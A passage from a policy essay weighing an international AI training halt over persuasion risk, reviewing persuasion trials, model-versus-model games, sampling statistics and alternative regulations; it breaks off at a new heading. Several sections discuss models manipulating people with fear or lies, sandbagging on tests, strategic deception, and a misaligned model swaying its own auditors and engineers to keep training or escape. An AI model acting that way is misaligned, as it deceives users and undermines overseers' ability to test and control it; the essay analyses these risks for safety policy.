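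Specialists may also be harder to persuade than volunteers. An engineer knows more about her own system than a survey participant knows about water policy, and she can check the logs. But she may depend on the same AI to summarise those logs, and if she is busy and has already approved 500 harmless requests, she may not examine the next one closely.

This route could cause more harm than any of the others, because the person being persuaded might control a weapon, a central bank's payments or the safeguards on the AI itself. Whether the harm could be undone would depend on the decision. An engineer can cancel a password she has given away, but no one can recall a launched missile or a model that has already copied itself to computers outside the company.

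## Whether tests could show that a threshold has been crossed

Developers cannot ethically test whether a model could talk an official into launching a missile, so they infer what it could do from safer evidence. They measure how much it persuades paid volunteers, compare its arguments with ones people have written, have it try to trick another model, or check whether it will attempt harmful persuasion at all. Some of these tests can show that a model needs closer study, but none can yet show that it has reached a level at which governments should stop its training.

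### Google DeepMind's trials in three countries

Only a trial on human participants directly measures whether people change their minds. The manipulation study that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026 is an unusually broad example. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, which covered public policy, finance and health in Britain (3,590 people), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). Each experiment had the same steps:

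1. Participants gave a starting view from 0 to 100. On policy, they rated a national proposal, such as a reform of India's farm subsidies. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.
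2. About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, Gemini had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had instructions not to deceive.
3. Participants gave their view again.
4. They then had two chances to act on it. One was free, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other cost them part of a small bonus, which they could donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or spend on a trial supply of the supplement.
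5. The researchers revealed that the campaigns, funds and supplements were invented, and used a quiz to check that everyone had understood.

The researchers counted people as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted a view as stronger if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages below follow from the study's counts and odds ratios.

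| Outcome | Read cards | Talked to Gemini, no instruction to manipulate | Talked to Gemini, instructed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: others whose view grew stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: opponents who changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
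| Finance: others whose view grew stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: opponents who changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: others whose view grew stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where it changed both opinions and what people did with their bonus. It also changed opinions on policy and won more signatures, but the rise in donations could have been due to chance. In health, it beat the cards on only one measure, and only when it had instructions to manipulate. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

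These differences don't show that people are harder to manipulate about health than about money. The health cards were much more persuasive than the policy cards, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and this made the model look weaker by comparison. In finance, a conversation may have helped people understand the funds better than cards could, which also counts as influence in this test.

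Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to act on policy and health, although fewer of them came to hold a stronger view. These comparisons combined the experimental groups within each country, so they show that populations react differently to the experiment as a whole, but not how much of the difference is due to AI.

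The study also covered only typed, one-to-one conversations. It did not test companionship or romance, where a manipulator may have the most influence, or a model's usefulness for writing propaganda. King says Google DeepMind plans to examine sound, video, images and models that can act on their own.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity separately from efficacy, their term for how much the model changed people's views and actions. To measure propensity, they had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt the institutions around them.

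Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only the hidden goal. Yet the policy results were nearly the same in both conditions. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it blamed another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. The study did not randomly assign individual tactics, so Gemini may, for example, have turned to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

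This study gives little support for replacing most human trials with a computer count of tactics, because tactics did not predict success. Propensity is a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, though it still matters for a deployed product.

The count is also uncertain. The model that did the counting correctly labeled about 95 percent of clear examples but only 57 percent of a set with many borderline cases. Specialists also labeled a few of the hard cases. Their agreement with the model scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with ordinary people was slightly worse than chance. Inspectors from two countries could therefore read the same transcript and disagree in good faith about whether it contained manipulation.

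### How many people a trial needs

It takes few people to show that a model persuades at all, but many to show that it persuades slightly better than another model or than a threshold allows. Suppose a tester wants to detect a difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale between two equal groups. She wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80 percent power), and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none (the 5 percent significance level). These choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula. If the standard deviation of people's ratings is 20 points, which is an assumption, the number of people she needs in each group is:

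2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 2² ≈ 1,570

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a 1-point difference would take about 6,270 people per group. Detecting a 13-point difference, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found between a persuasive AI and a neutral conversation, would take fewer than 40 per group.

The tester needs fewer people if she also asks for their views beforehand, because she can then adjust for much of the existing variation. If the correlation between the first and second ratings is *r*, she can multiply the required sample by 1 − *r*². If we also assume a correlation of 0.8, the 1,570 people become about 560 and the 6,270 become about 2,260.

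The saving varies a lot in practice. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026) reports that, across 50 trials, adjusting for information collected beforehand reduced the variance of continuous outcomes by a median of 13.3 percent. That would only bring 1,570 down to about 1,360. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) found much larger gains, with precision improving by up to 60 to 75 percent, using data from a study that asked Americans about their hostility to the other party before and after treatment. Persuasion trials resemble that study more closely, since they ask the same question twice.

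Google DeepMind's release test of Gemini 3 Pro shows why sample size matters. It found no significant difference in efficacy between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 189 of the 610 participants read cards. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* objects that the estimated odds of people changing sides were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro, and that the trial was too small to tell whether this difference was real. It also argues that Gemini 3 Pro was most likely the better persuader. The data are too noisy to give much confidence in that conclusion, but they don't support the opposite one either. A developer can pass such a test by recruiting too few people, so an agreement would have to require a minimum sample.

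Even a large trial can miss a scam that rarely works. If a scam fails on all 1,570 people in a group, its true success rate could still be about 1 in 520. At that rate, a fraudster who contacted a million similar people would find about 1,900 victims.

### Comparison with arguments from a forum

OpenAI once used a cheaper test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI gave its models posts that human users had already answered, and human raters scored both sets of replies for persuasiveness. A model's percentile was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model would score higher than a randomly chosen human one.

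OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) put the company's recent models at about the 80th to 90th percentile of humans in persuasiveness, and treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman. Those models are now long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

The method has problems that newer models don't remove. The raters judged the writing and need not have held the opinion it argued against, so a percentile of 90 doesn't mean that nine people in ten changed their minds. The human replies came from whoever chose to post, so a model can win with a poor reply, for example when a rater gives it 2 out of 5 and gives a careless human reply 1. The percentile scale also stops at 100, so it can't distinguish a model that narrowly beats every forum user from one that could persuade almost anyone.

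*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares this test with a covert experiment in which Zurich researchers had GPT-4o post on the forum itself. OpenAI's raters had placed GPT-4o at roughly the 78th percentile, but on the live forum it reached the 98th, partly by lying about who it was. At least one of its accounts claimed to be a rape victim.

Linch takes this as evidence that laboratory tests can understate what a model could do for an unscrupulous user. That is plausible, because an honest test excludes the invented identities a fraudster would use. However, the 20-point gap does not reliably measure the understatement, because OpenAI's percentile compared single replies by their ratings, while the Zurich figure compared accounts with real users by how well they changed minds.

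### Games between models

OpenAI also tested persuasion without human participants. Its tests of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, included two games played between models, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay (OpenAI, 2025). In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a second model, which plays someone who has just received some. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get the other to say a secret word without letting it guess the word.

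Games like these harm nobody, and a developer can run thousands overnight, on every new version of a model and in any language. MakeMeSay also tests whether a model can steer a conversation towards a goal without revealing it, a skill that most human trials leave out.

The results depend on the scoring method. A con artist that always asks for $3 may get paid more often than one that asks for $80, but collect less in total. A more basic problem is that the victim is a language model. It has no real need for the money, and it may give in to tricks that no person would fall for, such as a message that pretends to be a new instruction from its developer. Replacing the victim with a newer model can also change the score, even if the con artist stays the same.

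Using simulated people can also change the persuader's behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones.

### Tests of willingness

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, from FAR.AI, measures whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful. The test, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), uses three models. One plays a person who doubts a statement, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. The model under test is told to convince this person. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to statements supporting terrorism.

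The test detects failures that ordinary safety tests can miss. In 2025, leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. In the February 2026 update, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on plainly harmful subjects less than 10 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so almost always, up from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

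Small changes in the test conditions altered Gemini 3 Pro's result. Its attempt rate on these subjects fell to 75 percent when the testers removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 90 percent when the model did little reasoning before answering, and about 25 percent when it did a lot. The GPT and Claude models stayed near zero at either setting. An inspector who tried only one setting could therefore badly misjudge Gemini.

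The test is designed to measure whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. A weak argument for terrorism therefore counts as an attempt, but a refusal doesn't, even if the model could have argued very persuasively. For example, GPT-5.2 mostly refused when Costello and colleagues asked it to promote conspiracy theories. Those refusals reflect its training and reveal little about how well it would have argued if it had complied. To measure capability, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

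### A test before training ends

An agreement that halts training would need test results while training is still under way. The games and the Attempt to Persuade Eval are fast enough, but the model changes during the time it takes to plan and run a human trial. Even a developer testing for release can face this problem. OpenAI ran its human persuasion tests for o3-mini on a nearly finished version, then judged that the results still held after a little more post-training.

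A partly trained model is harder to assess because it may score low on persuasion only because it has not yet had post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found earlier that training a model specifically to persuade, or giving it better instructions, could make it considerably more persuasive. A low score halfway through training would therefore not show that the model would remain harmless after someone adapted it.

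Testers can partly address this by training a copy of the unfinished model to persuade and testing the copy. They would also have to try many sets of instructions and let the model write as much and as fast as it can. In the contest with expert debaters, AI lost its lead when the researchers limited the length and pace of its replies. A developer who wanted to pass a persuasion test could impose the same limits and remove them afterwards.

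The results would still not include future improvements. Google adds a safety margin to its thresholds to allow for uncertainty, and governments could do the same. But someone has to choose the size of the margin, and one wide enough to cover everything users might discover over the next year could stop many harmless models.

### The same test in different countries

Governments would want a model to get the same verdict whichever country tested it. Akbulut and colleagues adapted the policies, funds and sums of money to each country, which made the experiments realistic but meant that the test differed between countries. A proposal about farm subsidies in India, for example, has no exact British equivalent. If a model moves Indians by 12 points and Britons by 8, the difference could come from the people, the language, the subject, or the quality of the cards.

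The best remedy is to test many topics in each country, so that no single topic has much influence on the result, but this is expensive. With 1,570 people per group, two groups per trial, five languages and two topics in each language, a 2-point test would need 31,400 people. If first ratings reduced the sample as much as in the example above, the test would still need about 11,300 people. Testing every topic on every new version of a model would be unrealistic, although governments could limit the full trial to models that had already done suspiciously well in cheaper tests.

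Governments would also have to agree on which topics to use in the tests. An authoritarian government may refuse to let foreign inspectors test whether a chatbot can turn its citizens against the ruling party, although that is one of the abilities other countries would most like to measure. Governments could more easily agree to tests about bus lanes or pension rules, but inspectors would learn less from them.

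### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that can detect when it is being tested might hide its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 system card* includes an update on this behavior, called sandbagging. A developer could also deliberately train a model to argue badly whenever a conversation looks like an experiment.

Persuasive ability is easy for a model to hide. Mathematics problems have right answers, so if a model solves hard ones and fails simple ones, testers will suspect it of failing on purpose. If it writes a dull argument for a bus lane, they can't tell whether it held back or is a mediocre persuader. The participants in the experiment can't tell either, because they don't know how good the argument could have been.

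Outside testers found some evidence of this risk in 2025, when they examined Gemini 3 Pro and saw a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged that the model was not yet good enough at stealth for this to be likely to cause severe harm. Inspectors could look for hidden ability by training a copy to persuade, as described above, or by comparing the model's performance in tests with its performance in ordinary conversations that it had no reason to think were tests. A large unexplained gap would be a warning, but finding no gap would be only modestly reassuring, because a capable model might underperform in both settings.

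### What testers cannot ethically do

Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, so their participants risked only small bonuses on invented choices. The Zurich experiment shows that deceiving people who never agreed to take part can produce more realistic evidence, but no government should write that method into a treaty. Testers therefore have the least direct evidence about the abilities that matter most for a halt.

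Some experiments get closer without hurting anyone. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports one in which Anthropic had 50 professional analysts use its coding agent, Claude Code, to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts made four technical choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for, and the agent had instructions not to distort the data.

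The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. Those who already held the opposite view switched in 60 percent of cases. About half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the AI's. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so ordinary use may sway people less.

This design tested skilled people in the kind of work where they might supervise an AI, and its options were harmless. It is a better model for the danger inside an AI company than a debate with a volunteer about water policy. Still, accepting a colleague's reasonable choice of method is very different from ignoring evidence that a model has copied itself, which an engineer has strong reason to resist. King says Google DeepMind is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes influence, such as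 in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

There is also disagreement about how well the permitted experiments predict persuasion in real life. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that impressive laboratory results have not led to persuasion on a similar scale outside the laboratory. Linch guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly understood, lies between that of an average person and an average professional, despite its victories over experts in narrow tests, but also thinks the tests may not bring out everything a model can do. The same experiment can overstate a model's influence by supplying an attentive audience and understate it by forbidding lies and long relationships, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

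### What inspectors would need to see

An inspector from a rival country would have little reason to trust a claim that a model scored below a secret threshold. She would want the exact model version, the instructions, the plan for analysing the results, and the transcripts. Google DeepMind has published the materials for running its human trials, so others can repeat the method, but OpenAI did not plan to release its ChangeMyView test, according to *OpenAI Tests AI Persuasion Skills on Reddit's ChangeMyView Forum*.

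Publishing the whole test would let developers train their models on the questions. Inspectors could prevent this by publishing the method but keeping some of the topics secret until the test.

Transcripts are harder to share. A participant who explains why she distrusts vaccines, or which party she fears, has revealed private information that could endanger her in some countries. Privacy law or the consent form may prevent researchers from sending her words abroad. Transcripts in which a model makes a strong case for terrorism or child abuse are also dangerous to circulate. Removing names and harmful passages helps, but an inspector then can't check whether the missing passages contained the most effective manipulation.

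She could instead read the transcripts on the developer's premises, or run the experiment herself with participants who had consented to an international inspection. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provides for qualified testing teams, adequate resources and independent outside assessors. These would be sensible requirements for a treaty and would make cheating harder, but they would not settle what a given score means.

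### A warning and a halt

The best reply to all these objections is that an early-warning test only has to show when a model needs closer examination, not prove that it has crossed a threshold. Google used its cyberattack tests this way in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 difficult challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then gave it 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks, and it solved none from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level (CCL), but kept safeguards in place.

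Persuasion tests could serve the same purpose. A sudden jump in the games could lead to a larger human trial, and worrying results there could lead to tests on specialists, closer monitoring or a delayed release. A false alarm at the first stage would take up a few weeks of research, which is a reasonable trade for finding a dangerously persuasive model early.

False alarms do much more harm if the first alarm stops training. Suppose that 20 models take a test and one of them is dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10 percent of the time, which would be excellent for this field. On average it would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. That is tolerable for deciding which models to study, but if each alarm halted training, most of the models halted would be safe. A government whose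 company had lost months of work would have good grounds to dispute the result.

A cautious government could halt training unless the developer can rule out dangerous persuasion. Google already uses a similar rule for safeguards, adding them when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level. Whether training was halted would depend almost entirely on how much proof the government demanded. No current test can rule out that a capable model, after more training and months of conversation, could manipulate a few important people, so a strict standard would stop nearly every leading model, whatever its score.

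A halt based on persuasion capability would therefore need a harder second test to confirm the result of the first, as Google had for cyberattacks. Google could build that test because designers can make a simulated computer network as realistic as they like, and a model can attack it without hurting anyone. A comparable test of manipulation would have to show people carrying out seriously harmful actions that they believed were real.

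## Whether a training halt would reduce the danger

The case for an international halt over persuasion rests on five claims:

1. At some level of persuasive ability, a model becomes severely dangerous.
2. Further training would take models to that level.
3. Tests can show in time that a model is approaching it.
4. Limits on deployment would fail or come too late.
5. Governments would keep to the agreement.

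The idea that manipulation becomes dangerous at a certain level of skill is most plausible for a model that manipulates officials or its own supervisors. The harm from mass persuasion depends so much on how many people listen that there may be no particular level of skill at which it becomes severe. Tests can give a warning, but none can yet confirm that a model is dangerous enough to justify halting its training.

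Governments would also struggle to choose the level of persuasive ability that triggers a halt. If they chose "better than expert humans in a typed conversation", today's models would already qualify, and the agreement would halt AI development generally from the day it took effect. People who want a general halt have better reasons for it than the results of persuasion experiments. If governments chose OpenAI's old "critical" grade for persuasion, the halt might never begin. A useful trigger would have to lie between these two, and nobody has yet described one that would let two testers agree on whether a model had reached it.

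### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Whether further training makes models dangerously persuasive depends on the kind of training. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, is the largest study of this. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The smallest had half a billion parameters, and the largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, among the most advanced models at the time. The conversations covered 707 political issues, balanced between left and right.

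In conversations of about nine minutes, a model argued for a position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. The researchers also varied the models' size, their post-training and what the models knew about each person, to estimate how much each mattered.

Researchers gave open models of different sizes the same basic conversational training to isolate the effect of size. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added 1.8 points to its persuasive effect, compared with 1.6 points across all the models studied. However, larger models were not reliably more persuasive when their developers, rather than the researchers, had done the post-training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although both were probably much larger than GPT-4o.

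The researchers tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference. The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would most change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected which one to send. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues judged the boosted model to be at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

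OpenAI's own post-training produced an even larger gain, presumably while the company was trying to build a better assistant. In a direct comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, although the two were probably the same size.

Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving a model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1.

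| Change | Extra effect, in points | Effect without it | Would a cap on large training runs prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 (predicted) | 10.6 | Yes |
| OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 | No |
| Reward model, used with open models | 2.3 | 7.3 | No |
| Reward model, used with developers' finished models | 0.6 | 9.8 | No |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 | No |
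| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 | No |

The most persuasive combination of all these methods would move people an estimated 15.9 points on average, and about 26 points if they initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the factual claims it produced would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average condition. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When told to invent facts, a large open model made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

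### Diminishing returns to size

Each tenfold increase in training computing power adds 1.6 points to a model's persuasiveness. The researchers estimate that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would gain about 3.2 points, slightly less than GPT-4o gained from seven months of post-training.

An earlier experiment found even weaker returns to model size for single messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages by 24 models on ten American political issues, in an experiment with 25,982 people. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on the subject. Once a model can do both, extra size may not make its messages much more persuasive.

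A model can still be too small to persuade well. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive on request. A low enough limit on computing power would therefore prevent some persuasive models, but it would also prevent most other useful ones.

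These results are a poor guide to the most frightening cases. The models are now well out of date, and the experiments tested the persuasiveness of leaflets and nine-minute conversations. A much larger training run might teach a model to plan a months-long effort to win over a minister, or to deceive 20 engineers at once without contradicting itself, and neither skill would make much difference to a short argument about rail fares. The evidence shows that size adds little to the kind of persuasion researchers have measured. Anyone who wants a halt because of these longer or more complex forms of manipulation has to rely on general reasons for expecting larger models to be better planners.

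### What a halt on large runs would miss

If governments had agreed in early 2025 to ban training runs larger than any already completed, they would have prevented only the first gain in the table. Developers could still have made their existing models more persuasive, and users could still have given the models better instructions.

The ban would also not have covered small models. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold in PauseAI's proposed treaty and the European rules on systemic risk. Its developer, Meta, had already published the weights, so no agreement could have removed existing copies. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) concludes that even modest open models could become highly persuasive.

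However, turning a small model into a strong persuader is harder than it looks. The researchers improved Llama by having a specially trained GPT-4o, a much larger model, choose its replies, not by changing Llama's weights. They trained GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI runs and can monitor. They also needed tens of thousands of conversations in which they had measured people's opinions. At £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid persuadees in their later contests, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. A government could easily afford that, but a lone extremist with a laptop probably couldn't. He would also need a large open model to replace GPT-4o.

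A broader halt could stop developers from doing any post-training on a model that had crossed the threshold. That would prevent gains like GPT-4o's, but it could also block safety improvements, such as the training that taught GPT-5.2 not to promote conspiracy theories. OpenAI's 2023 framework dealt with this by allowing safety work to continue. With that exemption, an inspector would have to decide whether a change made a model safer or just more persuasive, and training a model to explain vaccines more clearly might do both.

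A training halt would not remove models that people already use. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the software executive Maya Mikhailov points out that most business customers don't use the most advanced models. The same is probably true of many propagandists and fraudsters. If GPT-4o from early 2025 is good enough for them, a halt in 2027 would do little to stop them.

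### Limits on speed and volume

If the danger comes from what people do with a model, governments can restrict that directly. The best evidence for such a rule concerns speed, since AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. The slowed AI still moved people nearly 10 points. A speed limit would therefore leave a chatbot about as persuasive as a world-class debater, and it would not limit the chatbot's hours or how many conversations it could hold at once. A platform would also have to cap how many strangers one account or customer could contact.

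In the experiment, some models regularly wrote more than the researchers asked for and others wrote less, so the researchers had to adjust their instructions every day. A platform enforcing a length limit would do better to cut messages off at a fixed length. People also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher on how human it seemed. A speed limit could therefore make a secret chatbot harder to spot, unless it also had to disclose that it was a machine.

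### Labels, identity checks and covert campaigns

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment on whether disclosing AI authorship makes people more careful about a message. Participants read messages about public policy that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a person, or unlabeled. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it. On average the messages moved people 9.7 points, and the labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they intended to share them.

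This kind of label shows whether AI wrote a message but not who paid for it. A reader may not care whether a human or a machine wrote an argument for lower tariffs, but may care a great deal that a foreign ministry commissioned it. The experiment didn't test labels that name a sponsor. Requiring disclosure also helps investigators, because an account that hides its use of AI breaks the rule even if everything it posts is true.

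Identity checks could limit how many people a propagandist reaches through fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms already use verification to control access, and they expect security to increase as AI becomes more capable. A propagandist who needs a real passport for each account can't easily open 5,000 accounts, though he can buy stolen passports or pay people to lend him theirs. But the checks wouldn't prevent manipulation by a chatbot that people chose to consult, or by an AI agent that already had an account inside a company.

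A ban on covert campaigns would make it illegal to hide who was behind an organised effort to influence the public. Because it would also cover human propagandists, courts would not have to decide how persuasive a campaign's software was. It would work best against domestic parties and companies, which a government can fine. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the ban, but it could still give platforms clear grounds for deleting the service's accounts.

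### Control of training for persuasion

Governments could also restrict post-training meant to make a model more persuasive. This would target the reward model in the levers study without stopping the rest of AI development. Companies that let customers train their models could refuse jobs meant to change political opinions, and researchers could keep the data needed for such training private. The UK's AI Security Institute already has a policy of this kind, under which Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts from their contests, partly because someone could use conversations with measured results to train a persuasive model.

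It would be hard to define which training a halt covers. A shop that trains its chatbot to sell more shoes is training it to persuade, and so is a clinic that trains one to help people quit smoking. A rule limited to politics would exempt both, but some of the skill their chatbots develop might carry over to political persuasion. GPT-4o's gain shows that a model can also become much more persuasive without any training aimed at persuasion, so developers would still need to measure persuasion after every major update.

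### Free speech

Opponents can fairly object that these measures restrict speech. Identity checks would expose dissidents who have good reason to stay anonymous, and a cap on messages could hurt a small campaign group more than a party that can afford television ads. American courts would probably reject some of these rules. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against anonymous campaign leaflets.

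A training halt would still raise this problem, even though it restricts what companies build rather than what anyone says. A government that stopped a model for being too persuasive would be acting because people found the model's arguments convincing, and it would have helped choose the topics for the test. A ruling party could easily convince itself that a model good at making the opposition's case was dangerous. Fraud and impersonation are safer to regulate, because a government can punish someone for posing as a victim's fiancé without taking a position on a political issue such as tariffs.

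The measures work against different dangers:

| Measure | Covert campaign aimed at voters | Popular chatbot with slanted answers | Model that manipulates its supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed and volume | Weaken each conversation and reduce their number | Little effect | Give supervisors more time to think |
| Disclosure | Little effect on opinions, but helps investigators | Could reveal who paid for the slant | No effect, since supervisors know it is an AI |
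| Identity checks | Make fake accounts more expensive | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on covert campaigns | Works against domestic groups, less against foreign states | Could cover secret payments | No effect |
| Control of training for persuasion | Slows improvement, but misses existing models | Little effect | Misses skill that develops by accident |
| Training halt | Stops future models only | Little effect | Limits how capable the model becomes |

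The first two columns give little reason to prefer a halt. It would have far greater downsides than the narrower measures, and propagandists would still have today's models. The last column gives more reason to prefer one.

### Where a halt would work better

Rules for platforms and customers can't restrain a model that its developer hasn't released. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned model might use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. Suppose auditors must decide whether a company may continue a training run. They interview engineers who have worked with the model every day for months, and they rely on the model's own summaries to get through a million lines of logs. A model misaligned in a way that favors continued training could influence the decision through the engineers and the summaries, without addressing the auditors directly.

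An automatic halt offers some protection against a persuasive model. If governments agree in advance that a certain result stops the run, nobody has to resist the model's arguments when that result appears. Someone who sensibly commits to the rule in January might be talked out of it in June, when the launch is a week away and the model has argued that the result is a measurement error.

A training halt would give incomplete protection because it still relies on people, whom the model might manipulate, to run the test, interpret it and decide when the halt should end. An agreement could give these jobs to people who had never worked with the model, and forbid them from using it to analyse the evidence. They would probably need another AI system to analyse the logs, so they would have to trust that one instead.

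The other good argument for a halt is that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. A developer may publish a model that seems harmless, and someone else may find a way to make it far more persuasive a year later. A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models would prevent this with much less disruption than a halt. However, someone could still steal the weights, which a halt would prevent by keeping the model from being trained.

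A training halt has to come early enough to reduce the danger. If a test detects the danger only once the model is already dangerous, stopping training leaves that version on the company's servers. Governments would have to set the trigger well below the level they feared, or order the developer to delete the model. A lower trigger would stop more harmless models, and deletion would be very hard to verify because copies of the weights fit on a few hard drives.

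### Persuasion as part of a wider trigger

The argument about supervisors depends on how a model tends to behave as well as how persuasive it is. A model that could talk an engineer into anything would be no threat to her if it always did as she asked. Persuasive skill would add to the threat if the model were inclined to escape. It therefore makes sense to treat persuasion as one part of a trigger for loss of control, alongside a model's ability to recognise tests, its tendency to evade oversight, and its access to important systems.

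Such a trigger would raise fewer false alarms. With the figures in the earlier example, a good persuasion test applied to 20 models, one of them dangerous, would flag an average of 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones. Suppose that a halt also required a positive result on an equally accurate test for evading oversight, and that the two tests made their mistakes independently. The results would then be:

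- dangerous models flagged: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- safe models flagged: 19 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19

If a halt required two tests to flag a model instead of one, about one alarm in five would be false, down from two in three, but the tests would miss a dangerous model 19 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The real figures would probably be worse, because a model that hid its abilities from one test could hide them from the other.

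Testing would also be easier, because testers could study whether a model can get an engineer to approve a request she should refuse, and so avoid most of the arguments about voters' true interests. A strong result could lead to tighter controls on the model's access, with a halt only if the model also tried to evade oversight.

This trigger would miss an obedient model used by a would-be dictator, who doesn't need it to escape or deceive its testers. Rules about elections, transparency and who may use the most capable models address that danger more directly than a halt, but they depend on institutions that person may be trying to take over.

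### Whether governments would comply

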